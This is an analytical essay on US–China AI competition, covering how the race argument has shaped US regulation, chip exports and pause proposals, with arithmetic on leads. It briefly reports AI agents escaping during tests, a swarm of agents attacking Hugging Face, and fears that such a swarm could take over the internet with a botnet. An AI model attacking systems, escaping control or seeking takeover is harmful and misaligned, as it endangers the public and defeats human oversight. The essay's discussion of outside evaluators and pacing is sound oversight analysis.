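### Reasons to worry anyway

The Chinese government can change its plans quickly. AGI was not mentioned in August 2025 but appeared in the five-year plan in March 2026, and in late 2022 the government abandoned its strict Covid policy within weeks. It can also mobilise companies, universities and laboratories behind a national goal, through what it calls the "new whole-of-nation system". If the leadership decided that superintelligence mattered most, it could order companies to hand over their chips. But that wouldn't give China any more chips overall,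 so a late start would put it at a disadvantage. The possibility of a sudden change is a good reason to keep watching China, but it isn't evidence that the leadership has made that decision.

A lack of public evidence can't be evidence that China has a secret programme, and it can be almost worthless as evidence against one. Those who argue that published plans prove nothing, because a real programme would be secret, are therefore partly right. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that China has a secret programme, and a 30% chance that such a programme would leave no public trace. Finding no trace should lower the 10% to about 3%. If the programme had an 80% chance of staying hidden, the figure would fall only to about 8%.

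The strongest argument concerns what Chinese developers can do, rather than what Beijing intends. A Chinese developer seven months behind puts pressure on American ones whether or not anyone in Beijing believes in superintelligence. If the leader slowed down for a year, the follower might pass it without having planned to. A government that wanted AI only for its factories could still end up with a superintelligence if one of its companies built it. *China's Next Technology Push*, from the American foreign-policy institute GMF, accepts that Beijing is concentrating on spreading practical uses of AI, but advises American and European officials to treat the five-year plan as a warning.

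This is a good reply to anyone who thinks China can be ignored, but it supports only the claim that China competes in AI, which Sheehan and Chan don't dispute. A follower's progress depends partly on having someone to learn from, whereas a state with a crash programme would press on alone and spend whatever it took. Even a commentary in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), treats strategic competition over AI as unavoidable, though it warns that each side's efforts to protect itself drive the other to go faster.

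### What would show a crash programme

Past crash programmes suggest how much spending to look for in China. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo Moon programme each cost about 0.4% of American economic output in their most expensive year. The same share of China's output would be about 560 billion yuan (roughly $80 billion) a year. China could afford that, since it is less than Meta plans to spend in 2026, but it would be hard to hide in a research budget.

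| Sign of a crash programme | Public record |
|---|---|
| The state takes over most advanced chips for one project | Market-run computing; feasibility studies for very large clusters |
| Spending on AI models jumps by tens of billions of dollars | A 7% rise in research and development spending in 2026, across all fields |
| The leadership sets a deadline for AGI or superintelligence | Deadlines for adoption and for general leadership in AI only |
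| The government buys every capable foreign chip it can get | It has discouraged some purchases |
| Leading researchers disappear into a state project | Reported advice not to travel to the United States |
| Companies stop publishing methods and releasing models | Official support for open-weight models |

Most of these signs could have innocent explanations if they appeared alone, but several within a few months would be much harder to explain away. The Wall Street Journal reported the travel advice in early 2025, and the authorities said they worried that researchers might reveal secrets or be detained abroad. A company might stop releasing its models simply to make more money from them.

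If Chinese researchers stopped publishing, that would be especially strong evidence that China was racing to superintelligence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Chinese developers have so far continued to publish, and their rivals can download many of their best models.

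## The race argument against and for regulation

Companies and politicians have invoked competition with China in debates over American technology law since at least 2018, well before most policymakers in Washington were asking whether China wanted superintelligence. When they use it against a rule, their argument has three premises: the rule would slow American developers down, China would not slow down with them, and losing some or all of the American lead would do more harm than the rule would prevent.

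Each premise has to hold for the particular rule, and much depends on whether that rule delays releases or slows progress. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If a law made every American developer test each finished model for four more weeks while it continued building the next one, the lead would shrink to about six months and stay there. A law that cut the pace of American progress by 5% would continue to shrink the lead, but slowly. At the recent pace of 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a seven-month lead equals nearly 9 points and the law would reduce it by 0.75 points a year, so China would need more than 11 years to catch up. With a 20% cut, it would need about three years. Both estimates assume that China would maintain its own pace, although a follower that learns from the leader's models might slow down too.

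### From Facebook to the Pentagon

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. According to Transformer, he called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and warned that American ones would fall behind if they couldn't innovate in areas such as facial recognition. He also told the senators that companies should get special consent for features as sensitive as facial recognition, so he wasn't asking Congress to leave the field unregulated.

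Congress passed no general privacy law, but Illinois already had a law on biometric data, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under it. In November 2021 the company switched off its face recognition system, citing public concern and unclear rules. Regulation probably helped push an American company out of a technology that China was using heavily. There is no obvious sign that the United States lost its lead in AI as a result, but removing one feature from one social network could hardly have had that effect.

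The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of large technology companies, lists later targets of the same argument: a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. None of them passed, though not necessarily because of the argument. The main privacy bill of 2022, for example, stalled partly because some Californians in Congress didn't want it to override their state's stronger law.

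The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, used competition with China to argue for a larger government role. Its final report, in 2021, recommended more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial developers, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The commission got much of what it asked for. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, well short of fivefold, and the Biden administration introduced broad chip controls in October 2022. Transformer, citing WIRED, traced the controls to a handful of officials, one of whom had worked at the commission.

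Some people making the case stood to gain from it. CNBC later reported that Schmidt had invested in AI companies while he chaired the commission. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, and his company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement with the message "America Must Win the AI War". He may well have believed it, and Transformer's article, which is critical of the industry, acknowledges that some advocates have legitimate concerns.

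### California's safety bill

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It was the first American proposal to require safety testing of powerful models before release, and it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill would have required their developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe.

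The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm, had stated an extreme version of the third premise in an essay, writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Even if he is right, some rules could be worth having. Suppose Chinese dominance and a catastrophic accident would be equally bad, and the chance of dominance is 20% and that of an accident is 5%. A rule that raised the first to 20.5% and lowered the second to 3% would do more good than harm.

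OpenAI's stated objections had less to do with China. It wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle national security. Wiener replied that leaving wouldn't help, because the bill covered any company doing business in the state. Anthropic, after obtaining amendments, judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it could have covered xAI. So the companies that knew most about the cost of complying disagreed about whether it was too high.

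The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He didn't mention China, but he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so if competition influenced him, he may have been thinking more about the state's industry than the country's lead in AI. The lobbying may also have mattered more than he admitted.

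Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that Wiener had also written.

### Global dominance as a national goal

In March 2025 OpenAI responded to the Trump administration's call for ideas for a national AI plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and found that every policy proposal mentioned the country. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by the government and the freedom to train models on copyrighted material. It also asked for relief from state AI laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. It said it wanted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" to prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's "autocratic, authoritarian AI". Transformer interpreted "beating China" as a catchphrase for everything on the company's wish list.

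The argument can be partly right, as with the copyright request. If Chinese developers train on books without paying and American developers have to pay, the Americans are at a disadvantage. But the disadvantage would be mostly financial, and developers that spend tens of billions of dollars on chips might be able to afford the payments.

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, which opened with the statement that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The administration promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, buy more AI for the government and discourage states from regulating AI. OpenAI got much of what it had asked for, though the plan contained nothing on copyright.

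This overlap is weak evidence of OpenAI's influence. In January, two months before the submission, Trump had already made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the AI Now Institute. Several of his advisers had come from technology investment or Scale AI, and may not have needed persuading. The administration also planned to test frontier models for national security risks and to enforce chip controls more strictly, so it did not treat the race only as a reason to remove rules.

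Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's first line made it harder for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. A single secondhand remark is weak evidence, but if it is typical, American talk of dominance helps make the second premise true by weakening the people who might persuade China to slow down.

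### Selling chips or withholding them

People who agree that the United States must beat China have drawn opposite conclusions about whether to sell it chips. Dario Amodei wants stricter export controls. He warned that if China built powerful AI first, it "could surpass us economically and militarily". In 2024 he described a strategy in which a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Other countries would then have to either become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a stronger military alliance. Officials in the Biden administration reasoned similarly. Transformer recounted that Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that the administration's every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

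Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". He would rather have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own.

The two camps disagree mainly about how soon AGI will arrive. If it is a few years away and would give its first owner lasting dominance, keeping chips from China now is worth the lost sales and the risk of a stronger Chinese chip industry later. Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's advisers, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He sees a long contest for customers and standards, which the US could lose if export controls create a competitor to Nvidia. Supporters of controls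 can point to DeepSeek's founder, who called the chip ban his company's main problem, while opponents can point to the Chinese government's subsidies for domestic chips since then.

Each camp's favoured policy also suits its business. Nvidia, which opposes the export controls, loses a large market under them. Anthropic, which supports them, competes with Chinese developers and buys chips that those developers might otherwise bid for.

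In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. The new policy may therefore have added little so far to Chinese developers' computing power.

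By November 2026, Washington was moving back towards restricting China's access to advanced chips. The New York Times had reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the board. While he was away, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Much of the momentum for restrictions came from the scandal, and neither side had produced new evidence about how long the race would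 last.

### The attempts to bar state laws

In 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about an AI race with China. Its chief executive argued that a rush into "a patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Senator Ted Cruz, who led the push for the ban in the Senate, also argued that light regulation was the way to beat China.

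Companies can object to differing state laws without appealing to competition with China. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, said some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do so. He also warned that the cost of complying with inconsistent rules could burden smaller businesses most. His group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Many state bills deal with uses of AI such as deepfakes and workplace surveillance, though, so the count doesn't show how much the states have burdened frontier developers.

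The group has also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it would be extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster. That may be a good reason for a single national law, but the estimate does not measure how much state laws slow the building of frontier models or shorten the lead over China.

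On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar on state AI regulation from the bill. Critics had objected that it would wipe out state protections for children, consumers and musicians without federal ones to replace them. The bar had more support than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they had lost. Still, the China argument had not been enough to secure a majority in a Republican-controlled Senate.

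A second attempt, through that year's defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue.

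The White House also opposed a bill in Utah, a Republican state. The bill, proposed by Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the state House, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then defeated a sitting Republican senator with 69.5% of the primary vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

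Other states went ahead with frontier safety laws. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, and by June 2026 Tech Times also listed Illinois among the states with such laws.

| Measure | Main requirements for the largest developers | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plan, ability to shut a model down, outside audits, liability for catastrophes | Dead since the governor's veto in 2024 |
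| SB 53, California | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| HB 286, Utah | Published safety and child protection plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Dead, but its author plans to reintroduce it |
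| FRONTIER Act, Congress | Risk framework, incident reports, independent audits | Under revision |

California's SB 53 allows a first, rough test of the premise that rules slow developers down. American companies kept releasing major models every few weeks after it took effect, and the pauses in their training during 2026 followed escapes and worrying test results, not orders from California. But SB 53 mostly requires publishing and reporting, so its first year can't show that SB 1047, with its audits and liability, would have been no more burdensome.

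### Money on both sides

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that raised more than $100 million. Super PACs are political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. The founders wanted light national rules instead of state ones, and said they would oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, thinks the real aim was to "intimidate" lawmakers out of supporting AI safety rules (Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*).

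Public First, a pro-regulation fund backed by Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterm elections, while its rival Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Forty-one of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future backed won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it was more effective.

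The most expensive direct contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act, and Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. In South Carolina, a Republican senator lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points, despite more than $4.1 million from Leading the Future. But Democrats were winning across the country, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler described in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* how Democratic candidates in Texas and Ohio had appealed to voters' unease about data centres. The results can't show what voters thought about a race with China.

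Critics of the race argument have interests of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which concentrates on catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving has close links to Anthropic and also funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that Transformer credits with shaping the Biden administration's belief in a race to AGI. Since its money has supported both promoters and critics of the race idea, it is hard to argue that it simply paid for a particular conclusion.

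### Trump's guardrails

In September 2026, after Amodei had called for slower development, Sam Altman rejected the third premise. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", he wrote (quoted in Boak, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Trump replied on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026).

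Vice President JD Vance compared companies' requests for regulation to "a Trojan horse". The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* took him to mean that large firms wanted terms that would favour them over competitors. Regulation can have that effect, since established companies can usually afford lawyers and auditors more easily than new ones. But this is a poor description of the FRONTIER Act, the main bill in Congress, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and sets stricter requirements for the larger ones.

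On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A government would probably prefer such an agreement if it accepted that AI was dangerous but feared that binding rules would make the country lose its lead.

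The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The following weekend, Trump told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails", according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He added that he didn't want regulations that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He still made the race argument but had softened the policy he drew from it. The election is a more likely reason for the change than anything Beijing had done.

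Trump also said in the interview that "China has no guardrails" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). Taken literally, this is false, because since August 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. But these rules are mostly about political content and social order, so the claim would be closer to the truth if Trump meant that China has no law like California's on catastrophic risks.

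### What has decided the outcomes

The race argument has succeeded most clearly with presidents, who can act on it alone. Biden restricted chip exports and Trump approved chip sales, both in the name of beating China. In Congress, the argument has often been used against new laws, which are easier to block than to pass, and Congress has yet to pass one on frontier safety. When opponents of regulation needed a majority to bar state laws, they failed twice. This pattern suggests that the difficulty of passing any law explains the lack of a federal frontier safety law at least as much as fear of China does.

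Supporters of regulation have also begun to use the race argument. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. He said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States "the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). He argues that clear national rules help developers compete. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Obernolte evidently thinks the government can stop a developer in an emergency and still keep the country ahead.

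The hardest question in negotiations over the bill has been what happens to state laws. In a June draft, Obernolte and Trahan offered a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development in return for audits of the largest developers every six months. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. The July bill would still have stopped states from adding requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one. Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes.

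When the new Congress meets in January 2027, the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so a federal law on frontier AI will need either dozens of Republican votes or Trump's signature. He hasn't said which guardrails he would accept.

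## The race argument in the debate over pausing

The race argument should be strongest against a pause, because a developer that stops training gives its rivals a bigger advantage than one that publishes a safety plan. Four texts have shaped the debate about pausing since 2023. A campaign group organised the first two, while people who build frontier models wrote the last two and asked for much less.

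### From a six-month pause to a ban

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that the first 1,100 or so signers included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Eventually, 31,810 people signed. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it wasn't asking anyone to withdraw existing products or end AI research, and that the request applied only to the few developers able to train such large models.

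The letter's signers cited the race as a reason to stop. They said the laboratories were "locked in an out-of-control race" and called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors". If the companies couldn't agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter doesn't mention China or explain how anyone would verify a pause. Its examples of technologies that society had held back included human cloning and eugenics. These are weak comparisons, because few companies expected to make money from cloning people and no government feared falling behind in it.

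No frontier developer announced a pause. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but if that was already its plan, the company was not giving anything up. Eric Schmidt objected that a six-month pause would "simply benefit China", and opponents of a slowdown have repeated versions of this argument since. Musk signed the letter and then founded xAI. These actions can be consistent, though they look hypocritical, because a person can want everyone to stop and still prefer racing to stopping alone.

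In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. The heads of the leading American developers did not sign. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

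A universal ban would avoid binding only the most careful developers. But somebody would have to enforce it in every country able to build superintelligence, and the one-sentence statement does not specify who. As a proposal to China, the statement has one advantage over the 2023 letter. A government that wants AI for its factories and has no crash programme for superintelligence would give up little by agreeing not to build it, but much more by agreeing not to train any model more powerful than today's best.

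### A request for tools

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei. They feared that automated AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing such research.

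The signers wrote that the world might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore accepted much of the race argument and treated it as a reason to prepare for a joint slowdown, though they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote more bluntly in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, who had left OpenAI and become chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

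This is good evidence that senior researchers at rival companies feel pressure from one another, but weaker evidence that they would accept an actual slowdown, because their employers give up very little by researching ways to pace AI development.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), an issue of the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, presented the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition as relevant to AI. In the Franck Report, written in June 1945, scientists working on the atomic bomb warned of an arms race and said that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long. They thought a surprise attack with the bomb would make international control harder to achieve. The government dropped the bomb on Hiroshima that August.

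### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) writes that in 2023 he rejected the idea of a slowdown because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Slowing down to study their alignment, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By contrast, he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how alignment succeeds and fails.

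He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

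Amodei's account of 2023 is a little unfair to the people who signed the letter, because they did say what the pause was for. They wanted companies and independent experts to write shared safety rules, and governments to set up regulators, audits and liability laws. His bacteria comparison is a reasonable objection to doing alignment research on weak models, but setting up a regulator takes years however capable the models are. In July 2026 he signed a statement acknowledging that the world still lacked the tools to pace AI development.

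Amodei doesn't want companies to halt training or technical progress. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess alignment during training as well as in finished models. Banks have a similar arrangement, in which supervisors sometimes work alongside the staff.
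2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman promised to match it and agreed that pacing was needed. Musk endorsed Amodei's call, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, but he thought research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding a model keeps criminals from using it and competitors from copying its answers, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test and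 not because of a public release.

Amodei went further in November and proposed that the law include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". But he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

Some critics think pacing asks too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserts without argument that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If even the most careful company's standards are inadequate, encouraging others to match them does not justify a race to superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported.

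### The cost of stopping, in months

The usual reply to all these proposals is "If we stop, they will not." When one company says this about another in the same country, a national law can answer it by stopping both at once. The reply is harder to answer when the rival is in another country. As an argument against every kind of pause, it requires four premises: that the rival could overtake during the pause, that it would refuse to stop in return, that nobody could check whether it had stopped, and that its lead would be worse than the danger the pause was meant to reduce.

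Whether the rival could overtake is partly arithmetic. A country that develops AI at a fraction *f* of its normal pace for *T* months loses (1 − *f*)*T* months of progress. If it begins *L* months ahead of a rival that carries on as before, it will end up

(1 − *f*)*T* − *L*

months behind. With a four-month lead, a 12-month stop leaves it eight months behind, while 12 months at half speed leaves it two months behind. The same lead would cover a four-month stop, eight months at half speed, or 40 months at 90% of normal speed.

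These figures assume that the rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. A follower that learns from the leader's models can maintain its pace until it catches up, but then it has no leader to copy. The table includes one case in which the follower develops half as fast after catching up, and another with a seven-month lead, the average lead Epoch AI found over Chinese models.

| What the leader does | Four-month lead, unaffected rival | Four-month lead, rival at half speed once level | Seven-month lead, unaffected rival |
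|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for 12 months | 8 months behind | 4 months behind | 5 months behind |
| Stops for 6 months | 2 months behind | 1 month behind | 1 month ahead |
| Half speed for 12 months | 2 months behind | Level | 1 month ahead |
| 90% speed for 12 months | 2.8 months ahead | 2.8 months ahead | 5.8 months ahead |

If a follower couldn't advance at all without a leader to copy, a pause by the leader, however long, would at worst let the follower draw level. No one knows how close China is to that extreme. GPT-4's long lead may be a sign that developers find it hard to go beyond a model they can imitate, but its competitors may simply have started far behind with fewer chips. Chinese companies copy a good deal from American ones, but they also employ capable researchers who would keep working during an American pause.

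Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and claims that coordinated pacing could do this without giving up the American lead. But however gradually the United States slowed down, a one-year delay would let a rival seven months behind reach those levels five months before it, if the rival's own progress were unaffected. His plan therefore works only if China slows down too, if China depends heavily on American progress, or if the United States first lengthens its lead.

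Amodei's plan includes lengthening the American lead over China. Besides export controls, he supports better protection against theft of models and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In a paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic argued that the task was largely "to decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". But these measures take time to work. Restricting chip sales this year mostly affects the models that Chinese companies train next year, while the United States would lose ground immediately if it paused.

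The arithmetic is much worse for a single company that pauses alone. The median lead at the frontier is about seven weeks, so a leader that stopped for a year would end up more than ten months behind. This is a good reason for companies to want a common rule, but it doesn't show that the United States would lose its lead to China under one.

### Whether the rival would stop too

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown some willingness to match each other's restraint by pausing some training and promising to admit outside evaluators. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profit-seeking companies can sustain joint pacing if the danger is great enough and each learns quickly when the other stops cooperating.

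The governments of both countries rejected Amodei's proposal. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article by Alberto, reported that Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". VOA reported that two months later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", but also said it needed watching.

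In China, the state-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Alberto also reported that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", but that account is secondhand.

It is unclear how much this reveals about China's willingness to slow down. Amodei proposed coordinating with Beijing while continuing to deny it advanced chips, so Chinese leaders could reasonably see his plan as a request to accept second place. They might reject that but accept equal limits on both countries, or they might reject equal limits too, since a freeze would preserve the American lead. Nobody has publicly offered them equal limits, so the second premise remains untested. The United States can't easily blame its own reluctance on China's, because Trump has also refused to slow down.

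### Evaluators inside the companies

A rival's promise to stop would mean little if nobody could check that it kept it. Checking has already begun between American companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors.

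METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's prior approval. Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. That report, based on one by TechCrunch, still described OpenAI's version of the arrangement as a promise.

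An early result shows how hard verification is even when a company cooperates. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. An evaluator would need this information to enforce a speed limit. METR could freely share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could speed up other developers. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a company and its evaluators might disagree in good faith about whether the company had kept to an agreed pace.

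That is less of a problem if competitors trust the evaluators and the evaluators have seen the evidence themselves. China would need evaluators it trusts in California, and the United States would need evaluators it trusts in Hangzhou and Beijing. Neither government has proposed this.

A complete stop might be easier to verify from a distance than a slowdown. The chips and electricity for a frontier training run are hard to hide, whereas inspectors would struggle to tell from outside whether researchers were working at half speed. But the leader would lose more of its lead by stopping than by slowing down, and even good inspections would not help if a rival openly refused to cooperate.

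### A lead against a catastrophe

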